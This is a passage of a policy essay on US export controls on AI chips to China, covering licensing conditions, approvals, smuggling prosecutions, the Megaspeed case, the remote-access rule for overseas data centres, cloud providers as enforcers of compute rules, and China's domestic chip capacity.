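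One condition caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50 percent of shipments to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had sent a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China, which would then have a third of the two countries' combined supply. The cap applies to each product separately, so AMD's MI325X would have its own allowance, and the rule does not directly limit how much computing power China gets in total. The exporter must also show that these sales will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need.

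An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must also check a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims. It must do this on American soil, so chips going from Taiwan to China pass through the United States, where the government collects its 25 percent.

The chips' recipient must screen remote users and keep out prohibited parties. The exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. American officials can check a chip's speed before it leaves but will find it much harder to check who is using it in a data centre in Shanghai.

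A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre outside China still faces a presumption of denial, so on this point the rule is stricter on Chinese companies abroad than at home.

None of these conditions governs how the buyer develops its models, and the laboratories test chips, not AI systems. The United States has attached detailed terms to chip sales to its main rival, but it used them to protect American supply and limit who could use the chips.

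### Approvals and deliveries

Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies applied to ship 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868, or about 26 percent. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports these figures from records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November.

The committee pointed out that the approved buyers included companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Tencent could receive 150,000 chips, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and BYD 4,000, or 31 percent of the total. However, the Pentagon added all of them except Tencent in June, after BIS had approved the sales, according to RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026). Tencent alone accounts for 17 percent.

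Very few of the approved chips seem to have arrived. In February a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)). By May about ten companies had permission to buy but none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said shipments had begun but were very few (Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026)). Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

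The approvals therefore show what the government was willing to permit, but they are a poor measure of the computing power China gained. Nvidia also does business with Chinese companies beyond its exports to China. Customers headquartered in China provided $7.9 billion of its revenue in the three months to July 26, 2026, about 8 percent of the total, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). That figure is based on the location of customers' headquarters, so it may include equipment for data centres outside China.

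### How many chips get through anyway

Official data on smuggling come mostly from prosecutions, which can't reveal the total because they include only the shipments that investigators found. In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments said they had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). In a Texas case, a businessman and his company pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s within eight months (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*).

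Journalists have looked for restricted chips in China. Bloomberg found plans for data centres in Xinjiang that could house nearly 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. Nvidia replied that asking for chips online is very different from building a working data centre, and that it does not service restricted chips (RCR Wireless' *Nvidia confident on resuming sales of H20 chip to China* (2025)). Reuters examined more than 150 Chinese documents and identified over $3 billion worth of plans and facilities that relied on restricted Nvidia processors. Voice of America's *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia* notes that this sum includes construction and power as well as chips. Both investigations' figures are at least partly based on plans, so neither shows how many chips are in use.

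Chip controls have also been evaded at the manufacturing stage. According to the House China committee, TSMC made nearly three million chips for a shell company acting for Huawei. These were not Nvidia processors, so the number is not directly comparable with the other figures, but the case suggests that monitoring factories matters at least as much as monitoring resellers.

Smuggling does not seem to have made the controls pointless. Chinese companies would have had little reason to seek millions of older chips, with a 25 percent fee, if they could easily have got that many illegally. If every approved chip had arrived, China would have received more than seven times as many as the Xinjiang plans called for, so the US government's licensing decisions could matter more than smuggling.

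BIS has struggled to keep up with both rulemaking and enforcement. Tom's Hardware reported turnover of nearly 20 percent among its rulemaking and licensing staff. At a hearing in July, Kessler called his enforcement unit overburdened and defended a request for another $215 million (Legis1). Between October 2025 and November 2026, BIS added no companies to its Entity List, the blacklist of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy American goods.

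### The Megaspeed case

BIS resumed listings on November 23, 2026 with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. The New York Times had reported a year earlier that Megaspeed spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors and allegedly made them available to Chinese companies or sent them to China. Nvidia denied at the time that Megaspeed had ties to China, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*.

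The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June its agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. Nvidia put the company on its own "no sell" list that month. BIS took another 17 months to blacklist it and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Republican Senator Pete Ricketts demanded an explanation for the delay, and Democrats opened an inquiry into Nvidia's influence over the investigation (The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026)).

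Nobody has publicly established that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. American authorities announced no charges against the company in their November statement, and Megaspeed says it operates lawfully and complies with export controls. Singaporean police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations, but warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role. They are still investigating the company and six other people, according to Head Topics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*.

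The case became a political scandal because Alice Huang reportedly had an affair with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation). China calls the spying accusation groundless, and the US attorney general said in November that investigators had not reached a conclusion. Jensen Huang resigned on November 12 and returned 11 days later. Trump confirmed that he had personally pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate him, according to Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China*.

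### Why the rules keep changing

A change of president explains the end of the Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration also reversed its own chip policy. It restricted the H20, backed down within three months, and then allowed exports of the more powerful H200 before the end of the year.

American law makes chip controls easy to change. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS change its rules without prior notice or comment, and the January 2026 rule took effect the day it was published. In May 2025 BIS used a press release to stop enforcing the Diffusion Rule without changing the rule itself, which stayed on the books for another 18 months. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's auditors whether the press release was itself a rule, while companies had to judge the legal risk for themselves (Pillsbury).

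Trade bargaining gives officials a reason to use this freedom. Once Washington had traded H20 licences for Chinese concessions, China had good reason to ask for more, and American companies had reason to doubt that any restriction was permanent. A control that officials might trade away is a poor basis for common rules because other governments cannot tell how long the control will last.

Nvidia lobbied hard for looser controls. Jensen Huang called the restrictions a failure that had helped Huawei, and he met Trump the week before the H20 reversal. Observer credits his lobbying with helping to reopen the Chinese market in 2025. Nvidia also opposed a chip-export provision that Congress dropped from a defence bill, according to Roll Call (2026). The effect of this lobbying is hard to separate from that of the trade talks, which were adding pressure for looser controls at the same time. Nvidia's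 access to the president did not prevent the April 2025 restriction.

Departments within the administration also disagree. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the November 2026 rule. WilmerHale reads this unusual statement as a sign that departments were split over whether to issue the rule. A week later Treasury Secretary Bessent, who had defended trading away the H20 controls, publicly criticised the Commerce Department for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner. BIS released the rule within days of Huang's resignation, but people in the industry had long expected the rule, so the scandal probably affected its timing more than its content.

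Congress has mostly pushed for tighter rules. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress review advanced chip sales as it reviews arms sales. The bill would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). In June the committee's chair, Brian Mast, proposed an amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), that would write chip controls into the export law. This would make the controls harder for a president to bargain away, but also harder to update as chips improve.

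### Has the aim stayed the same?

Defenders of American policy can reply that the changes in detail all serve a constant aim. Chips improve every year, so a government that wants to keep China a fixed distance behind has to keep moving the threshold. The administration has never approved sales of Blackwell chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad had applied continuously since November 2023. That requirement remained in force when the Diffusion Rule moved it to a different part of the regulations, and when the government decided not to enforce that rule.

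This is a fair description of the core of the policy, but it does not fit the H20 and H200 decisions. A government that was steadily raising a threshold would not restrict the weaker H20 in April 2025 and permit the stronger H200 that December. In 2023 the government wanted to deny China advanced chips, but by December 2025 it wanted to sell China some of them so that Chinese companies would buy fewer from Huawei. Both policies could in principle preserve an American lead. But a million H200s in Chinese data centres would be a failure under the first and possibly a success under the second, so officials who agree on the aim can still reverse each other's decisions.

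Even if the United States consistently aims to keep the best chips from China, third countries can still be left unsure how many they will be allowed to buy. BIS eased its controls on the United Arab Emirates in July 2026, then in November introduced a new licence requirement that exempts only transactions between certain preapproved entities, as Holland & Knight explains. A Malaysian company that began planning a data centre in January 2025 would have expected a national cap from May that year, seen BIS abandon it, and then needed a licence from November 2026.

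## Can cloud providers enforce rules on the companies that train models?

Export licences control who receives chips, but once the chips are running in a Malaysian data centre, for example, the operator decides who uses them and can end a customer's access within minutes. Some researchers therefore want cloud providers to check their customers, report large training runs and cut off developers that break the rules. In November 2026 the US government began to require some of these checks, but only to limit how much computing power Chinese companies can rent.

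### What a provider knows and what it could do

A chip seller knows who placed the order and where the chips went. A cloud provider also knows how many chips each customer is using, for how long, and roughly how much power they draw and how much data they exchange. It needs most of this information to send bills and keep the machines running. It can therefore act on a violation during the training run.

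*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, proposes using this advantage for regulation. The government would set the rules and the cloud provider would help apply them, much as banks help enforce laws against money laundering. The provider would have four jobs.

A cloud provider enforcing rules on the companies that train models would start by securing its own data centres so that nobody could steal a customer's model weights. It would also record who its customers were and how much computing they used, and pass some of those records to the government. Both jobs require little beyond what a careful company already does.

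The third job, verification, is harder. The provider would confirm the customer's identity, including who owned a company that might be a front for somebody else. It would then work out what kind of job the customer was running. Thousands of chips that run at full power for weeks and constantly exchange results are probably training a large model, whereas chips that answer users' questions tend to work in smaller groups and get busier at certain times of day. Finally, it would estimate how much computation the job had used:

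operations = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved.

If a customer rents 40,000 H100s for 100 days and runs them at 30 percent of their peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second, the chips perform about 1.03 × 10²⁶ operations, just above the 10²⁶ reporting threshold in Biden's Executive Order 14110. The provider knows the number of chips and the hours, but it may have to guess the percentage of peak speed. At 20 percent the total would be 0.7 × 10²⁶, and at 50 percent it would be 1.7 × 10²⁶. A provider can therefore rule out most customers from its records of chips and hours, but a customer near the threshold would have to supply more information or let the provider measure how hard the chips were working.

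Finally, the provider would enforce the rules. If a developer failed to report a training run or broke another condition, the provider could limit or end its access. Heim and colleagues also discuss regulating the providers themselves and coordinating the scheme internationally. Without coordination, a developer that disliked the checks could rent computing power in a country that had none.

### What a provider cannot see

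A provider could easily miss a training run that its customer divided up. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a developer could split a run equally among three providers by copying the unfinished model from one to the next. In the example above, each provider would see only about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the threshold. Only someone who could combine the providers' records would notice, and probably only a government or an international body could do that.

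Training and ordinary use are also getting harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempted answers and learns from the ones that succeed. Producing those answers involves the same kind of computation as answering paying users, so a cluster doing this training can look like one running a popular chatbot. The provider could inspect the customer's programs and data more closely, but customers pay partly for the assurance that it won't. Some also use hardware that keeps their data encrypted while the chips process it.

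Even a complete record of the computation would reveal very little about safety. It would show that a developer had trained a large model, but not whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or whether the developer had tested for this properly. A provider could ask for a test report before running a model, but someone qualified would have to judge it. Cloud providers are much better placed to find the developers that a conduct rule covers than to decide whether those developers have followed it.

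### The customer-identification rule that never took effect

The US Commerce Department proposed to make part of this scheme law in January 2024. The proposal would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to tell the department when one of them trained a large model that could assist malicious hacking. The department could also have ordered providers and resellers to restrict particular customers or countries.

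The proposal drew on an order that President Trump signed in January 2021 and on President Biden's Executive Order 14110. No final rule seems to have followed. Trump revoked Order 14110 a year after the proposal, which removed much of the basis for the reports on training runs. Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, a newsletter on chip policy, notes that both administrations had proposed customer checks and still calls the lack of cloud oversight a "glaring gap".

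This left the US government short of basic facts. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government needs information about cloud providers' operations to know how Chinese companies use rented computing power and how they get around existing controls. The paper's own estimates of China's computing power vary widely because this information is missing.

### The remote-access rule

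Washington eventually chose to regulate through the hardware. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an export control from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), places duties on companies that supply chips to foreign data centres and on the operators that hold the chips. Accounts of its starting date vary because BIS announced the rule on November 15 and put the text on public display the next day. It took effect when the Federal Register published it on November 19, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, but companies already have to comply.

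One of the rule's two licence requirements covers chips going to Malaysia and the four other countries that BIS singled out for their higher risk of diversion. BIS will consider applications case by case, taking account of how well each country enforces its export controls and how closely it works with BIS. American-owned recipients are exempt as long as their suppliers file the monthly reports, which name the parties and list the chips.

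The other requirement depends on who will use the chips, and it applies to data centres everywhere outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from Macau or any of 22 listed countries under American arms embargoes, including China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 of Nvidia's older H100s or 223 of its newer B300s would exceed the threshold.

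Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company. Their combined TPP is about 7.9 million, so this part of the rule does not apply. If the Chinese company rents another 300, the total rises to 12.7 million. The operator then needs an American licence, even if it bought every chip years ago, because BIS treats the new use as a new transfer of the hardware. According to WilmerHale, an American-owned data centre in the same country would need one too, because the exemption for American companies does not cover this requirement.

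The rule is also designed to block obvious ways round the threshold. Chips in several data centres count together if the sites share work over a network. The rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. If a data centre refuses to say who its customers are, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt, which gives the supplier a reason to ask.

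A Chinese developer could apparently still rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated operators, but this would be of little use for frontier training. A cluster of 757 H100s would need about 14 years to perform 10²⁶ operations at 30 percent of peak speed. A developer that wanted 25,000 chips would need 34 such operators and a way to train across all of them. The threshold is low enough to stop a Chinese company from renting a frontier cluster without a licence, as long as suppliers and operators identify the company correctly.

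Data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS says that those without a licence will face future export restrictions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that the text does not make clear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. A&O Shearman notes that the text does not define a significant volume, though the 12 million threshold is a reasonable guess.

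Washington's power over foreign providers comes from the threat of export restrictions. American officials cannot switch off a server in Johor, but they can threaten to withhold the next shipment of chips, much as they could with an ordinary chip buyer. That should work well on a data-centre company that wants to expand or replace its chips every few years, but less well on one planning to switch to Huawei's chips. BIS also threatens governments. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

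### Gaps and legal doubts

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. A Chinese company that can no longer rent a large cluster in Malaysia could therefore try to rent one in Virginia. The customer checks proposed in 2024 would have applied to American providers. Without them, the government has tightened the rules for foreign data centres but left the domestic gap open. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026) predicts that BIS will address this gap.

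A larger difficulty may come from an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for users of online shops and social media. A data centre can provide any amount of computing to a Chinese company for such systems if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The exemption does not cover systems that generate text, images or software, so somebody has to check that a cluster is used only to rank videos and never to train a chatbot. Heim and colleagues assign this kind of verification to cloud providers, but the customer would have a strong motive to disguise its work.

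The Singapore-based company DayOne runs two of the largest data-centre sites in Johor and gets 69 percent of its revenue from a single customer with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk believes this is ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, which runs huge recommender systems and also trains frontier models. If so, rules enforced through DayOne could reach a major developer of those models. But DayOne would struggle to enforce them, because it couldn't cut off this customer without seriously damaging its own business.

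BIS may also lack the legal authority for parts of the rule. It previously advised that export law did not cover rented computing, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access but that Congress has not passed. BIS now maintains that a 2023 rule already required a licence where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it invites companies that broke that rule to report themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past arrangements contestable. A court could reject some of them, and a later administration could withdraw the whole new rule as easily as this one introduced it.

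BIS will decide on rental licences case by case and has not published a list of the factors it will consider. ChinaTalk reports that BIS expects about a hundred extra applications a year. BIS could approve nearly all of them or almost none without changing the rule.

### How much computing China rents

Published estimates agree that China rents a substantial share of its computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China rents foreign computing equivalent to 1 million H100s in 2026 and will rent 2.8 million by the end of 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, which reports the study, puts the country's total at 4.6 million in 2026 and 8.8 million by the end of 2027. The rented share would rise from about 22 percent to 32 percent, and renting would account for more than two-fifths of the growth. The totals include guesses about Chinese-made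 chips, legal imports and smuggled chips, so any error in those guesses also affects the rented share.

ChinaTalk reaches a similar figure of roughly a fifth for November 2026, down from more than a third in its April estimate, because it now uses a new model of China's total supply. But rented chips tend to sit in larger clusters than Chinese ones, which makes them more useful for frontier training. Counting only clusters suitable for training the most advanced models, ChinaTalk puts the rented share at a third, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, or roughly as much computing power as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

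Three sites in Johor hold about 94 percent of the capacity at the overseas sites with likely Chinese tenants that Epoch AI tracks, by ChinaTalk's count. DayOne runs two of them and Bridge Data Centres runs the third. Inspectors would have little trouble finding buildings like these. The hidden part of the market is harder to measure, because a company such as Megaspeed, the Singapore firm that BIS blacklisted in November, can rent capacity under its own name and may then pass it on.

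ChinaTalk also estimated that, by the end of 2028, the new rule would delay China's frontier computing power by a little over a month for every 10 percentage points of rented computing it stops. A six-month delay, the figure in the article's title, would require stopping somewhat more than half of the rented total. The estimate covers computing power, not the quality of Chinese AI, which can also improve through better algorithms or by learning from American models' outputs.

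The Trump administration has refused some overseas projects. Records that the House released on November 19 show that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned all the applications without acting on them. Approval would have added about as much computing power as China's entire rented supply, so restricting renting while allowing these purchases would have made little sense.

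### Are providers neutral enforcers?

A provider that enforces common rules should treat customers alike, regardless of their nationality or who requests enforcement. No cloud provider is publicly known so far to have cut off an AI developer for breaking a safety rule, so the best evidence comes from other kinds of disputes, three of which involved Microsoft in 2025.

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection, but had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Both statements can be true, because Khan could lose his email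 while the court kept its services. Many Europeans nevertheless concluded that an American president could interrupt an international court's work through its software supplier.

In July 2025, the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft soon suspended Nayara's email and other services, in effect applying European sanctions in India. Nayara complained that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. It took Microsoft to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

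The third case involved no sanctions. In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and in September it disabled some storage and AI services for a unit in the Israeli defence ministry. So a provider can enforce its own conduct rule on a powerful government customer. But Microsoft acted only after journalists reported the storage, and it said its review had relied on its own business records and not the customer's content. A developer that quietly broke a training rule might go unnoticed for just as long.

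Oracle provides an example closer to AI training. ChinaTalk reports that in early November 2026, Oracle cancelled a planned five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials expressed concern. The remote-access rule did not exist yet, and Washington got the result it wanted without a formal order. This approach is quick and convenient, but it left Tencent with no published rule to comply with and no obvious way to appeal.

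In these cases the providers were responding to governments, a court and bad publicity, and none was applying a standard that the affected countries had agreed on. They could still be useful enforcers, just as banks apply sanctions they had no part in writing. But a government in India or Brazil deciding whether to accept cloud-based enforcement has to assume that an American provider will obey American law first. Its fear of abuse (p in the earlier illustration) would be lower if an international body decided when a provider should cut off a developer, and if the developer could appeal before losing access.

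### Do the largest providers make rules uniform, or can they block them?

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, which seems to make a common rule easier to apply. A regulator could get all five to run the same checks on customers in every country where they operate, and a developer that failed the checks would have few other places to find tens of thousands of chips. Such a rule would cover OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent from the hyperscalers.

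Google and Meta own their hardware, so no outside cloud provider can report their training runs. A rule enforced only through cloud contracts would be stricter for developers that rent hardware than for those that own it, so regulators would also have to impose the same reporting duty on companies that train models in their own data centres. Even where the developer is a separate company, the cloud provider may profit from the success of the company it is supposed to police. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic.

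The largest providers also matter less where the November rule is most needed. The known Chinese tenants in Johor rent mainly from DayOne and Bridge, neither of which is a hyperscaler. DayOne, Bridge and Amazon all need American-designed chips, so a uniform rule on rented computing still depends on control of the hardware. The rule would lose much of its reach over smaller providers if good Chinese chips became widely available.

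The hyperscalers have considerable bargaining power with the US government, though it seems to fall short of a veto. They could not stop the government from imposing the data-centre requirement on their foreign sites, and Oracle gave up a large contract before any rule required it. But the government would need their records and engineers to run any system of checks. It could hardly punish Amazon by shutting down services that hospitals and banks use, so it would have to rely on fines or limits on new data centres. The hyperscalers also benefit from the exemption for American-owned companies, although there is no public evidence that they obtained it by lobbying.

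Other governments have less power over these companies than Washington does. The Delhi court case suggests that a country with a large market and functioning courts can sometimes change a provider's decision, at least where American law leaves the provider free to choose. If Washington had ordered Microsoft to suspend Nayara's services, the company would have had to break either American law or an Indian court's order. A treaty that relied on cloud providers would have to specify whose order prevails in such a case, and the United States would have to accept that another country's order might sometimes prevail.

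## How long can the concentration last?

American control of AI computing would weaken if China could mass-produce good substitutes for American-designed chips, or if developers learned to build powerful models with far fewer chips. China's chip factories are far behind and will probably stay behind for the rest of this decade. But developers get more out of each chip every year, and export controls can't easily prevent that.

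### What Chinese factories can make

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. Chinese factories have no EUV machines, so they must make the finest patterns in several passes with older DUV machines. SMIC reached 7 nanometres this way in 2022, which according to CSIS was well beyond what experts had thought possible. Making even finer patterns this way would mean throwing away many more faulty chips.

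Goujon and colleagues estimate that China could make about 1.2 million Ascend processors in 2027 if very few of the chips work and a quarter of the country's 7-nanometre capacity goes to making them. If half the chips work and half the capacity goes to Ascends, it could make more than 6 million. Nvidia shipped 6 million of its much more powerful Blackwell chips in the four quarters to the third quarter of 2025.

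Those scenarios cover only the processors, but high-bandwidth memory (HBM) probably limits output more. No Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). Huawei sells a card with HBM of its own design but has not said who manufactures it. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, plans to start limited production of HBM3E, a type of HBM, by the end of 2026. Only 20 to 30 percent of its HBM3E chips are usable, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, according to unnamed sources in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. In tests, CXMT's chips performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

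Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to a September estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and perhaps 1 percent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. For 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, a combined gap of 99 times. For 2026, the memory gap is 73 times and the gap in computing power per gigabyte is almost 3 times, which would put Huawei at only about half a percent. That is well below the 2026 estimate, so most of this year's Ascend chips presumably use foreign memory from stockpiles or unofficial channels.

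Other figures make Huawei look stronger. In April, DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecast that Chinese companies would ship 2.12 million AI chips for data centres in 2026, more than twice as many as in 2025, and have about 13 percent of the world market. Chip counts overstate Chinese companies' strength, because a weak chip counts as much as a strong one. Huawei also claims that its chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, but it gave no sales figures, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. Orders suggest that Huawei will earn about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* (2026). Nvidia earned $33.8 billion from data-centre computing in one quarter of 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

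Chinese companies announce new products well before they can make them in quantity. At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei said it had moved up the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960, to early 2027 (City News Service, *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*, 2026). But an analyst quoted in dpa-AFX's *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026) noted that the new system built around the chip looked smaller than the one Huawei had outlined earlier. The table separates what China has now from what companies or analysts expect later.

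| | Already running or tested | Announced or forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend chips | Ascend 950 in large-scale commercial use, according to Huawei | 960 in early 2027, 970 in 2028, 980 in 2029 | City News Service |
| Huawei's largest tracked data centre, Horinger | 81,000 H100 equivalents | 141,000 in early 2028 | Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* |
| CXMT's HBM3E | Samples, 20–30% usable | Limited production by the end of 2026 | The Standard |
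| EUV lithography | A reported prototype | 5-nanometre chips in 2026, in volume in 2027 | CSIS |
| Transistor density | DUV chips only | A match for 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031 | Kiến Thức |

Progress toward the EUV target already looks behind schedule. In autumn 2026, the head of Huawei's consumer business still said the industry had to rely on DUV machines.

### Does China need to catch up?

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that about 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which counts computing power by owner, puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025 and falling. Smuggling makes such figures uncertain. Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million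 H100s into China through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total.

CSIS argues that, whatever its national total, China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to keep up, and that its government can concentrate them there. Horinger, Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre. But if Horinger's chips ran at 30 percent of their peak speed and worked as one machine, they could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order, in about seven weeks. A Chinese developer could therefore in principle do a very large training run entirely on Huawei's chips.

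In practice it would be difficult. Chinese laboratories still train largely on Nvidia chips and use Chinese ones mostly to run finished models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. DeepSeek, for example, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend chips in a new data centre to run its models. CSIS also expects concentration to stop working as a strategy once a single frontier model needs millions of chips.

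An embargo on chips can keep China's share of the world's computing power small for years while some Chinese laboratories still reach the frontier. Even one capable laboratory outside an international agreement could undermine a rule on dangerous training runs.

### Do the controls backfire?

ASML's chief financial officer and Nvidia's Jensen Huang both argue that export controls help Chinese competitors. This is plausible because a Chinese factory that can buy the best foreign machine has little reason to try an unproven local one, so the local manufacturer gets few orders and little chance to improve. If the factory loses access to foreign machines, or fears that it will, the local manufacturer gains a customer.

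This seems to have happened to YMTC, which makes flash memory for storing data. The United States put it on the Entity List in 2022. According to Goujon and colleagues, YMTC responded by working closely with Chinese toolmakers and reportedly now gets more than half its tools locally. By early 2026 it had 13 percent of the world market for its main product.

The other view is that China wanted chip independence anyway, and the controls mainly slow its progress. Beijing set up its first national chip investment fund in 2014 and launched the Made in China 2025 industrial plan in 2015. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also traces China's domestic chip production to years before the current AI boom. These early dates support this view better than policies from 2019 to 2022 do, because by then Washington had already restricted Huawei and Chinese officials could see that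 more controls might follow.

The dates show that China would have tried without the 2022 controls, but they don't show how hard. A jump in investment after 2022 would suggest that the controls increased its effort. Goujon and colleagues report that China's share of global production of older chips rose from about 17 percent in 2015 to 32 percent in 2023 and 40 percent in 2025, or about 2 percentage points a year before 2023 and 4 a year afterwards. The acceleration fits the claim that controls backfire, but much of the money initially went to foreign equipment suppliers. Their sales in China grew very rapidly in 2023 and early 2024, perhaps because Chinese factories were stockpiling equipment while they could still buy it.

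Since then, the five leading foreign toolmakers' sales in China have fallen by about 3 percent a year, while those of the top five Chinese toolmakers have grown by 36 percent a year. Foreign companies still have roughly three quarters of the market. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the government was requiring chipmakers adding capacity to buy at least half the equipment for it from Chinese companies. Beijing may have been reacting to American controls or pursuing the plan it had held since 2014.

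Controls seem to backfire most where China already has a decent substitute. Flash memory production depends mainly on machines that deposit and etch thin layers. Chinese toolmakers build these machines fairly well, and the flash maker YMTC recovered from the controls within a few years. Advanced processors depend much more on lithography machines, which Chinese toolmakers build badly, and SMIC has struggled to get below 7 nanometres. Controls can limit output for many years when China has no decent substitute, even if they also lead more Chinese engineers to work on the problem.

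The AI boom complicates this comparison because it has made memory scarce and expensive. Tom's Hardware reports that CXMT earned a net profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The company could have invested much of that in better memory even without US controls.

The next few years should provide better evidence on whether the controls slow China down or backfire. If CXMT matched SK Hynix's yields by 2028 using mostly Chinese machines, the case that they backfire would become much stronger. The MATCH Act could stop foreign engineers from maintaining machines that Chinese factories already own. If those factories' output then fell and stayed low, the controls would clearly be slowing China down, at least until its toolmakers caught up.

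### Would older Nvidia chips keep China dependent?

Trump justified selling H200s to China partly as a way to reduce demand for Huawei's chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) judged that the decision and Congress's growing interest in restricting remote access together sent mixed signals about the aim of American policy.

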